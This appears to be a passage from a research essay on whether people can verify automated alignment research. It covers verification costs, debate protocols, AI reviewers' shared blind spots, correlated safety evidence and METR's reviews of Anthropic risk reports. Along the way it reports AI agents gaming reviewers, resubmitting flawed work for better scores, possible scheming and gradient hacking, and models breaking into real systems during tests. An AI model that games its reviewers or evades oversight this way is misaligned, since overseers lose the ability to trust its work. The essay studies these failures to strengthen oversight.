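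An AI reviewer might also rate its own model's output above better work by people, and so could reject a researcher's sound method in favour of a worse one from an agent. Hiding the authors' names may not help if the reviewer gives higher ratings to work that resembles its own.

### Comments that are worth checking

Even a correct comment from an AI reviewer takes time to confirm. OpenAI takes this cost into account in its system for reviewing code. In a November 2025 talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz explains that a comment should appear only if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of verifying it and the expected cost of being wrong. As a formula, this is:

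*p* × *S* > *V* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the money it would save by preventing a problem, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a bug would cost $2,000, a false alarm costs $100, and a reviewer earns $150 an hour. If checking a comment takes ten minutes, which costs $25, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 6% chance of being right. If checking takes an hour, the threshold is about 12%.

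Checking a comment can easily take an hour. Trębacz sometimes thought a comment was wrong and learned only after an hour of investigation that it was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade comments also found them hard to judge when they hadn't written the code themselves. Someone reviewing an agent's experiment usually hasn't written the code either.

OpenAI's code-review model can catch more bugs by making more comments, but then a smaller proportion of the comments are correct. OpenAI trained it to focus on problems that developers would want to fix, and gave it access to the whole codebase instead of only the latest changes. By late 2025 it reviewed every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. Those reactions are evidence that the comments were useful, but not that the model found most of the bugs.

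The formula needs some adjustment for alignment research, where a missed flaw could be extremely expensive. If missing a flaw would cost $1 million, an hour's check is worthwhile even when the comment has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being right. But a team with 300 reviewer-hours a week would need more than 13 weeks to check 4,000 such comments, and would expect to find one flaw. When hours are scarce, the team should start with the comments that have the greatest expected saving per hour of checking. If two possible flaws would be equally serious, the team should check one that has a 1% chance of being real and takes five minutes before one that has a 5% chance and takes an hour.

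Trębacz also warns that developers may treat the model's approval as proof that code is safe and stop looking for problems themselves. Another risk is that a model that both writes and reviews the code may learn to write code that its own reviews don't flag.

### Debate and the judge's time

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes training AI systems by having them try to win debates judged by a person. In a debate, the opposing system has to find the comment most worth checking.

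Suppose an agent claims that a training method makes models more honest, and supports this with an analysis with 1,000 steps. At half an hour per step, a person would need 500 hours to check them all. In a debate, the opponent has to name a faulty step, such as step 412, where the agent left failed runs out of the average. The judge examines only that step, and the opponent wins if the objection is right. If the debaters are good enough to find any fault, the agent's best strategy is to make an argument without faults.

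The same idea works when the argument is too long to write out. The agent divides its main claim into ten smaller claims, the opponent disputes one, and the agent divides that one into ten more. After three rounds they reach one of 1,000 small steps, and after six rounds one of a million. The judge therefore follows only three more rounds when the argument is a thousand times as long.

Irving and colleagues expressed this in terms of complexity theory. A judge who can check only short proofs can settle the problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle the problems in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. It includes finding the winner of many complicated games. However, the honest debater might need an impractical amount of computing power to win.

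Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, the basis for the Lean proof mentioned earlier. If a task takes *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, even against an opponent with far more computing power. The number of human judgements does not have to grow with *T*. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, a fixed number would be enough for a task of any length.

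Real people are less consistent, so the theorem also covers judges who answer "yes" with some probability. The number of judgements then depends on *K*, a measure of how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in these probabilities. If changing each of them by one percentage point can change the probability of the final answer by at most five points, *K* is 5. The judge has to estimate the disputed probability to within about 1/*K*. The number of judgements this takes grows with *K*², so doubling *K* makes the judge's work about four times as long.

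This is a serious restriction for some safety arguments. Suppose a conclusion holds only if all 1,000 independent steps hold. If the probability that each step holds falls from 100% to 99.9%, the probability that they all hold falls to 37%. *K* is then at least 600, and *K*² is more than 300,000, so checking every step would be quicker. Debate saves the most time when the conclusion does not depend on a long chain of uncertain judgements.

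The theorem also assumes that the task can be broken into steps that people judge well on average. That may be true of reading code or checking a citation, but other questions, such as whether an honesty test represents real use, may not have simpler parts. The debaters also have to be skilled and must not cooperate to deceive the judge.

An honest debater may also know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. A dishonest opponent could spread a flaw over so many steps that neither system can locate it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate for this case in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it does not have to point to a single error. Their guarantee again holds only if small changes in these estimates have little effect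 on the conclusion.

### Passing one result in five to people

A developer could also have an AI reviewer read everything and send only suspicious results to people. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, 100 of which contain a serious error, and a person takes four hours to review each result. People would need 4,000 hours to review all 1,000. If the AI reviewer sends them 200, they would need 800 hours, which is 80% less.

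The saving may be smaller, because suspicious results are often the hardest to check. If each takes eight hours to check, people spend 1,600 hours checking and the saving is 60%. Either way, nobody reads the other 800 results, so any error the AI reviewer misses in them ends up in the developer's work.

Suppose the AI reviewer flags 90 of the 100 errors, and people recognise 70% of the errors in the results they read. The last row of the table assumes the AI reviewer has a blind spot.

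| Arrangement | Reviewer-hours | Errors in results nobody reads | Errors people catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review all 1,000 results | 4,000 | 0 | 70 |
| People review the 200 flagged results | 800 | 10 | 63 |
| Two people separately review each flagged result | 1,600 | 10 | 82 |
| People review 200 flagged results, but the AI reviewer has a blind spot | 800 | 42 | 41 |

Without the blind spot, people who review only the flagged results catch almost as many errors as they would by reviewing everything, in a fifth of the time. If two people separately review each flagged result, and their mistakes are independent, they catch more errors than a single review of everything would, in less than half the hours.

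Using AI to do the checking depends on the AI reviewer flagging the right results. Its own confidence may be a poor guide. The agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested gave themselves an average 32% chance of being right on tasks where they succeeded 93% of the time. Their confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, so picking the results with the lowest confidence for further checking would have been no better than picking at random.

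### Shared blind spots

The last row of the table assumes that 40 of the 100 errors are of a kind that the model makes when it does the research and usually overlooks when it reviews. It still flags 90% of the other 60 errors, but only 10% of these 40. People therefore never see 42 of the errors, and more human review of the flagged results would not find them.

Adding more AI reviewers may not help much either. If each reviewer missed 10% of errors independently, two would miss only 1%. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same 36 errors in the blind spot, the number of errors that people never see falls only from 42 to about 37. The copies would usually agree, which might make the developer more confident than it should be. The same problem affects Anthropic's transcript monitor. It also affects debate, where neither system will dispute a step that both mistakenly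 accept.

An AI reviewer from another developer might have different blind spots, although models trained on similar text may also make similar mistakes. People can check for blind spots by reading a random sample of the results that the AI reviewer did not flag. In the example, reading 100 of these would take 400 hours. People would expect to find about one error if the reviewer had no blind spot and about four if it did. The sample reduces the time saved from 80% to 70%, but without it the developer would have little chance of noticing a blind spot.

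Agents can also learn what a reviewer misses. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records about AI in research and peer review. It concludes that tests on a fixed set of papers can overestimate how reliable AI reviewers will be once authors can study the reviews and adapt. Some authors have put hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Authors can also revise a paper repeatedly until it gets a better review, without improving the evidence.

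An automated researcher could resubmit flawed work very quickly. If a reviewer misses a flaw 10% of the time, and an agent rewrites and submits the same flawed result ten times, the result has a 65% chance of being accepted at least once, assuming the reviews are independent. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, since many agents in Anthropic's and Arcadia's experiments resubmitted work simply to get a better score. A developer could limit resubmissions, or require a person to review any result that an AI reviewer has already rejected.

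Planting errors is another way to measure what reviewers miss. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used language models to choose 25 errors to insert into an AI-written paper and to rate each as easy, medium or hard to find. This takes much less expert time than having experts look for unknown errors. But a model may be unable to invent mistakes it would not recognise, so AI reviewers could do well on such a test and still miss a large class of errors. Developers could make the test harder by including real errors that earlier AI reviewers missed and people later found.

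## Judging a whole body of safety evidence

Random samples and planted errors can show how often reviewers misjudge single results. A developer deciding whether to use a new model also needs someone to weigh all the honesty tests, audits, interpretability findings and monitoring records together and assess how safe the model is. This assessment is part of the conceptual work that Carlsmith considers hardest to evaluate.

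In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that automated research could produce badly mistaken assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next and estimate the probability that it is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer uses that model to help assess its successor. If the estimate is wrong, the developer may therefore be relying on a misaligned model for the next assessment.

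Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a developer that fails to align the new model but is confident it has succeeded. The plan could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the model, but then the developer would at least know that it had failed.

### Judgements that people make badly

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People can see at once whether a program has found a bus in a photograph, even though they can't write down exact rules for recognising one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so a second reviewer is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. For example, most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity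 in 1905.

An overall assessment depends on several judgements of this kind. Someone has to decide how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in use, whether the research as a whole has covered enough of the possible dangers, and how far the errors in different studies are related.

Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. The developer trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts until its papers contain 8 errors that reviewers notice and the same 20 that they don't. The papers have improved, but reviewers now find 29% of the errors in them, down from 80%. If the reviewers judge the agent by the errors they find, they will think it has become ten times as reliable.

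Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`. If the model under test can see the file's name, it learns what the test is for. A reviewer could fix this in seconds, but may not check for it because human researchers rarely make such a mistake.

### Ten papers that rest on one assumption

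An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, the theory that, roughly, a trained AI system behaves like a character it learned from human writing. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading for the same reason.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that before reading the papers, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would do this only once in 1,024 attempts, so the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02%:

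0.2 × (1/2)¹⁰ / (0.2 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.0002

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model would pass every test. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10%. With this probability, the same formula gives a 2.5% chance that the model is scheming, a hundred times the previous figure.

| Papers, all with reassuring results | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | If they share an assumption that is 90% likely to be right | If that assumption is 99% likely to be right |
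|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.46% | 0.27% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 2.44% | 0.25% |

For a single paper, the doubt about the theory raises the chance of scheming only from 11.1% to 12.1%, so a reviewer of one paper could reasonably treat the assumption as a minor caveat. Ten reviewers could each do this and be right about their own paper, but the assumption becomes the main source of risk when someone combines the results.

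Another 90 papers of the same kind would hardly reduce the estimated chance of scheming, however carefully people checked them. One study that raised confidence in the theory from 90% to 99% would reduce it from about 2.5% to below 0.3%.

A cautious developer might instead give each AI-written paper less weight, for example by assuming that a scheming model passes each test five times in six. After ten papers, the developer's estimate would be a more cautious 3.9%. After 100, it would be about three in a billion, because the developer is still treating the papers as independent. To avoid overconfidence, it has to allow for the possibility that all the papers are wrong together.

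Papers can also be related because agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, or a whole field shares methods and concepts. It is easy to spot when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but other connections can appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues mention gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If a new model learned to do this, every paper that had assumed it was impossible would become unreliable at once.

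### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published an overall assessment of its own models in August 2026. According to a security blogger's guide to it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the assessment is 186 pages long, and Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given either its experience with earlier models or its alignment assessment of the new ones, and "somewhat unlikely" given either its experience with deliberately adversarial training or how it trained the new models.

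The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims that support it, so it depends on how independent those claims are. If Anthropic learned about its earlier models mainly through similar alignment assessments, a blind spot in those assessments would weaken two of the claims at once. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could create such a blind spot.

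METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

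They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker.

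A conclusion that rests on a model's limited abilities becomes less secure as models become more capable. An overall judgement can also depend heavily on which evidence the reviewer sees. Someone who carefully checked every result in the public version, but did not see the withheld examples, could have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

The review appeared nine and a half weeks after the report. That includes the time Anthropic took to check the review, so it is a poor guide to how long the three reviewers worked. One full-time week each would be 120 reviewer-hours, and three weeks each would be 360. Either would be a modest expense for a leading developer. The review gave an informed second opinion on Anthropic's argument, but the reviewers had no independent access to the underlying data.

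### What more access can and cannot settle

Reviewers have sometimes had more information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted draft and its own internal review, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. For a March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR's confidence in March came partly from the fact that people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to deploy a model.

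In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available in July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

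The evidence may also be incomplete without anyone realising it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. An AI agent helped find the relevant transcripts, and Anthropic reported three incidents in July. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the agent had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

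Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further incidents as serious as the four. At one minute each, people would have needed about 153,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts. Anyone who uses this finding in an overall assessment therefore has to decide how far to trust Claude's reading of transcripts about other Claude models.

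### Why the work is hard to divide

A hundred reviewers can check 100 papers independently, but a reviewer who has read only one paper may miss an assumption that matters only when papers are combined. Someone has to compare the papers, and the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of papers. At 15 minutes per pair, comparing the 45 pairs in a set of 10 papers would take about 11 hours, and comparing the 4,950 pairs in a set of 100 would take more than 1,200 hours.

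Even comparing every pair of papers may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another when no two of them do. For example, when someone tosses two coins, there are three facts to learn: how the first coin lands, how the second lands, and whether they match. Learning one of these gives no information about either of the others, but learning any two reveals the third.

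Reviewers can save time by listing each paper's assumptions and having a program group the papers that share one. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertainties affect one another, which safety engineers have proposed for this purpose. Both methods depend on somebody noticing the assumption, and physicists who believed in the aether, for example, might not have thought to list it.

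Adding reviewers also does little to speed up the final assessment. Suppose 100 papers take 12 hours each to check, and one person then needs 90 hours to combine the results into an overall assessment. If everyone works 30 hours a week, ten reviewers take four weeks to check the papers, and the assessment takes another three. Twenty reviewers would finish checking in two weeks, but the assessment would still take three. Several people could divide the assessment by topic, but someone would then face the same difficulty in combining their conclusions. They could instead each write a complete assessment and compare them, which might reveal mistakes but would multiply the hours of work.

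Outsiders could provide some of those second opinions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that developers' claims are too imprecise to verify. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. Scientists outside the industry would have different incentives and might question assumptions that developers share. Publishing would be difficult when developers want to keep the evidence from competitors. In the autumn assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

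### Compressing the research into a few new studies

Basing the judgement on fewer papers would make it easier. An agent could choose the most important ones, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically produce a few completely new studies that capture the findings of the whole body of research. They call this compactification.

To measure how well it has worked, a second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the original papers' conclusions. Better predictions give a higher score. A developer could train agents to improve this score, and people would check the new studies instead of the originals.

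Checking 200 papers at 12 hours each takes 2,400 hours. If an agent condensed them into five studies, reviewers could spend 60 hours on each, perhaps enough to rerun the main experiments, and still need only 300 hours. They would also have 10 pairs of studies to compare instead of 19,900 pairs of papers, and one person could know all five studies well.

The main risk is that the score measures agreement with the original papers, which may be wrong. If all 200 are based on a false theory, the new studies can repeat the mistake and still score perfectly. An experiment that tested the theory might be the most useful study of all, but it could score low because it would not help anyone predict the conclusions of papers based on that theory.

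The score could also favour studies that leave out exceptions. If 198 of the papers found no sign of scheming and two did, a second agent that always predicted "no sign" would be right 99% of the time, even though the two exceptions might be the most important papers. A developer could score exceptions separately, and people could read a random sample of the original papers. Reading 20 of them would bring the total to 540 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to check all 200. However, a sample that small would probably miss both exceptions.

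Bowkis and colleagues present compactification as an idea for future research. Before relying on it, a developer could test it on a collection of papers with known errors and see whether people who read only the new studies reach the right conclusion.

### Whether people do any better

People also make these mistakes when they assess safety without automated researchers. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In its original review of the same section, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's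 evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues include biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among the bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. If people are this unreliable, a flawed AI assessment might still be better than a human one. An agent could compare all 4,950 pairs of papers in a collection of 100, which few human teams would have time to do.

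Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains the same kinds of error, but they expect the errors in AI research to be harder to find. Human researchers also seek approval, but training optimises agents for it more strongly. Copies of one model are also more likely to share mistakes than different people are. Agents can produce far more papers for someone to combine, and they may eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

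These are reasons to expect a difference, but they don't show how large it is. A developer could measure part of it with another experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team searches for them with AI help. Running the same exercise on papers by people would show whether their errors are easier to find.

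## How much checked research fits into a lead of a few months

A developer that leads its competitors by a few months could put a great deal of AI labour into alignment research. In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that each month of lead would give the developer as much work as 15,000 researchers do in 15 months. That is 225,000 researcher-months, and people would have to decide which of the results to rely on.

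### Finnveden's calculation

Finnveden imagines a cautious leader that improves its models as fast as its competitors do, until further progress would carry a serious risk of AI takeover. It then stops, and spends its whole lead on alignment research by running copies of the model it has. He makes four assumptions:

- The developer trained the model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. The same chips can generate about 23 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.
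- Each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second.
- A hundred tokens contribute as much to alignment as one second of a human researcher's work.
- The model writes those hundred tokens as ten parallel streams of ten.

Each stream needs to write only ten tokens to match a second of human work, so an artificial researcher does five seconds' worth every second. It also works 24 hours a day, while a person works eight:

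(50 / 10) × (24 / 8) = 15

An artificial researcher therefore does 15 months of work in a month. Together, the chips do 23 million / 100 = 230,000 seconds of human work every second. Finnveden divides this by 15 to get about 15,000 researchers. This seems to be a mistake, because the 15 includes a factor of three for longer working hours and the 230,000 does not. Dividing by five gives 46,000 researchers, so his assumptions imply three times as much work as he reported.

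The assumptions affect the result far more than the slip does. Finnveden writes that he "more-or-less made up" the hundred tokens. He also points out that AI systems will have different talents from people, so some research tasks will take longer to automate than others. Developers may also be unable to get this much work from a model safely, he adds. But a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power, over four months instead of twelve, would give the developer about 1.5 million researchers.

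He also warns that the gain could be much smaller if the work depends on human supervisors, who may be too slow or too few. He imagines agents inventing new programming languages and writing huge programs in them while a person tries to settle a debate about whether one line creates a security hole.

### Four minutes for a month's work

Suppose the developer has 100 reviewers, each working 160 hours a month. They have 16,000 hours, or 960,000 minutes, to review 225,000 researcher-months of work:

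960,000 / 225,000 ≈ 4.3 minutes

Working 160 hours a month each, 100 reviewers could check everything only if the checking ratio (time spent checking divided by time spent producing) were below about 0.00045. Leike's estimate for NeurIPS papers is 0.012, which is 27 times as high. At that ratio, the developer would need 2,700 reviewers.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026), Simon Lermen reaches a similar conclusion by counting words. Lermen assumes 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second, which adds up to roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read 600 million words a week, or slightly less than 100 million a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as these people could read.

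For the readers to keep up, summaries would have to reduce a 90,000-word book to nine words. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and the number of agents grew with it, by 2030 the agents would be writing about a million times as much as the readers could read.

### Reading only the conclusions

One could reply that nobody needs to read most of this text, because research consists largely of dead ends. A laboratory head does not read every page of a colleague's notes. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems to produce the 372 results released in October, and mathematicians could ignore the thousands of failures. Similarly, a developer using the results of Anthropic's August experiment would mainly need to study the ten winning methods out of 1,601.

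Scientists already work roughly this way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. They may also have checked some of the other answers outside the conversation.

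To see how much the reply helps, suppose a lead lasts four months and agents spend 1,000 hours on each paper, which is Leike's estimate for people. Finnveden's researchers would write 144,000 papers. The 100 reviewers would have 64,000 hours to check them, or about 27 minutes per paper.

Reviewers do sometimes work that fast. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging entries from a three-day AI safety competition. The organisers estimated 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback, and this proved about right. But while half an hour is enough to judge a weekend project, confirming a result that took six months of work takes longer. Schipper also found it harder to judge consistently than to judge quickly. Over eight reports, Schipper's standard fell by three quarters of a level, a change detected by a script written to check for it.

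At 12 hours per paper, the reviewers could check about 5,300 of the 144,000 papers, or fewer than 4%. Reading only the conclusions is therefore not enough. The agents would also have to discard or merge 26 of every 27 papers without losing the important ones, which may be possible if most are minor or repeat one another.

AI filters could do some of the discarding. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for how many results people must review to find one sound result:

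reviews per sound result = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *w*))

Here *p* is the share of results that are sound, *r* is the share of unsound results the filter rejects, and *w* is the share of sound results it rejects. Suppose one result in 20 is sound. Without a filter, people have to review 20 results to find a sound one, which takes 240 hours at 12 hours per review.

Nie and colleagues tested filters on research-level mathematics problems, allowing each to reject at most 5% of the sound answers. When one model voted repeatedly on whether each answer was right, it rejected 36% of the unsound ones. At that rate, people would need to do about 14 reviews. The new filter has one model search each part of an answer for possible errors while another judges whether each error is real and serious. With extra training for the judge, this filter rejected 62% of the unsound answers, which would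 reduce the reviews needed to between eight and nine, or about 100 hours of work. On competition problems it rejected 90%, and people would need to do three reviews.

The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models, so better ones might filter more. But they had to know which answers were right to measure how many sound ones the filter rejected, and an alignment team has few known answers to the questions it cares about most. The team might calibrate the filter on easy problems and then lose many more sound results on hard ones.

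Reviewers also have to read some of the failed attempts. Suppose agents report that they tried 500 ways to get a harmful action past a monitor and all of them failed. Those failures are the evidence that the monitor works, so a reviewer has to check whether the attempts were any good. If 450 were trivial variations on one trick, they are much weaker evidence than 500 distinct attempts would be.

### What 64,000 hours would buy

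How many results people can check in four months depends heavily on the kind of result. In the table, all 100 reviewers spend all their time on one kind.

| Type of result | Reviewer-hours per usable result | Results in 64,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in alignment theory, checked in Lean | 12 | about 5,300 |
| Training method scored on existing benchmarks | 17 | about 3,800 |
| Written proof in alignment theory | 31 | about 2,100 |
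| Mechanism traced across 20 short prompts | 60 | about 1,100 |
| Training method that needs a new test | 130 | about 490 |

The figure for existing benchmarks comes from Anthropic's August experiment. It includes up to 100 hours spent choosing benchmarks for ten failures, 50 hours reading a sample of transcripts and 20 hours studying the ten winning methods. The written proofs take 21 hours per correct proof, as at First Proof in October, plus an assumed 10 hours to judge whether a proof's assumptions fit a real system. The Lean proofs need the same 10 hours and another 2 to confirm the formal statement. The 130 hours for a new test are also assumed, and the 60 hours for a mechanism are based on Anthropic's rough figure from March 2025.

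The table's figures for the harder kinds of work are optimistic because they are calculated as if every reviewer could do all of them. If only five of the 100 reviewers could trace mechanisms inside a model, they would have 3,200 hours between them and could confirm about 53 mechanisms.

An overall safety assessment does not fit into the table, since adding reviewers does little to speed it up. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report appeared nine and a half weeks after the report. A four-month lead is about 17 weeks, enough for one review at that pace. If the review found a serious problem and the developer retrained its model, there would be no time for a second review. A developer's own staff could probably work faster.

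### Whether something else would run out first

Review limits the pace of research only when it is the scarcest input, and in most sciences something else is scarcer. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

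The scientists who save time with AI save nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports that 89% of them spend more than a tenth of the time they save on checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

The survey supports the general idea that when one stage speeds up, work piles up at the next. It is weaker evidence that reviewers will be the bottleneck in alignment, because many of the scientists surveyed are waiting for laboratories. Alignment researchers usually need chips to test a hypothesis, not animals or chemicals, so the main possible bottlenecks other than review are different. Hall also notes that the survey recruited from online panels and may have included too many frequent AI users.

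#### Computing power

Finnveden's calculation uses every chip to write text and leaves none for experiments. A quarter of the world's AI chips in early 2023 had roughly the computing power of a million Nvidia H100s. If the developer split the chips equally between writing and experiments, the experiments would get about 360 million H100-hours a month. The agents would do half as much work, enough for 18,000 papers a month.

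| Possible limit | Needed for each result | Results per month |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, for small models | 100 chip-hours | 3.6 million |
| AI labour | 1,000 hours of research | 18,000 |
| Chips, for production models | 1,000 chips for a week | about 2,100 |
| Review of a paper | 12 reviewer-hours | about 1,300 |
| Review of a mechanism inside a model | 60 reviewer-hours | about 270 |

On these assumptions, AI labour is never the tightest limit, and for small models neither is computing power. Each method in Anthropic's August experiment trained for about half an hour on one chip. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a 2026 paper that tested AI agents on whole research projects, also concludes that computing power is not the bottleneck.

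Computing power matters more when researchers need to retrain models as large as the ones people use. If each result takes 12 reviewer-hours, computing power limits the number of results more than reviewer time does once each result needs more than about 270,000 chip-hours, or 1,600 chips for a week. This threshold would be lower for a developer that kept using some of its chips to serve customers.

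Developers can also use computing power to save reviewers' time. In First Proof's October test, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a harness running on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. If each answer took about 11 hours to review, reviewers spent about 16 hours per correct answer on Astra's work and 12 on ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil therefore cost about $205 more per correct answer and saved about three and a half hours of review, or roughly $60 per hour saved. Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour, and a developer with four months left might pay far more than that.

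#### The running time of experiments

Finnveden's agents work 15 times as fast as a person, but their speed doesn't shorten training runs. Some safety questions, such as whether an improvement survives extensive further training, require long runs.

Suppose such a test takes three weeks and reviewing the result takes two days. If each test depends on the last, a four-month lead has room for five rounds, and eliminating the review would not make room for a sixth. If the test took two days and the review three weeks, there would still be room for five rounds, but halving the review time would allow about ten. A developer deciding whether to add reviewers should therefore compare the two delays for the question it is studying.

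#### Choosing what to study

David Africa argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026) that carrying out research is no longer the main difficulty. Africa expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. People would still have to decide which questions matter and turn vague worries into precise questions, for example by defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to test for it.

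Africa considers five research programmes, three of which had explicitly said that they lacked the right precise questions. Africa expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as fast by suggesting definitions for people to judge, with no sudden improvement for at least 18 months. As a warning, Africa mentions Google DeepMind's work on debate, which progressed slowly even with a strong team and access to automation. One of the unexpected obstacles was that the AI juries made mistakes that were too similar.

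*Africa* acknowledges that the evidence on AI's ability to formalise problems is thin, and some of its forecasts are already out of date. *Africa* expected automation of well-specified mathematical work to lag behind machine-learning experiments by 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI released its 372 results seven months later. However, that release provides little evidence about AI's ability to choose questions, since the problems were already well known.

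Choosing research questions and reviewing results take time from the same people. A senior researcher who can tell whether a definition of honesty is useful is also the best person to judge a paper that relies on it. If the 100 reviewers spent a third of their time choosing questions, they could review only two thirds as many results. That could still be worthwhile if it led to better questions, but the throughput model would not show the benefit, because it counts accepted results regardless of their usefulness.

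#### Institutional capacity

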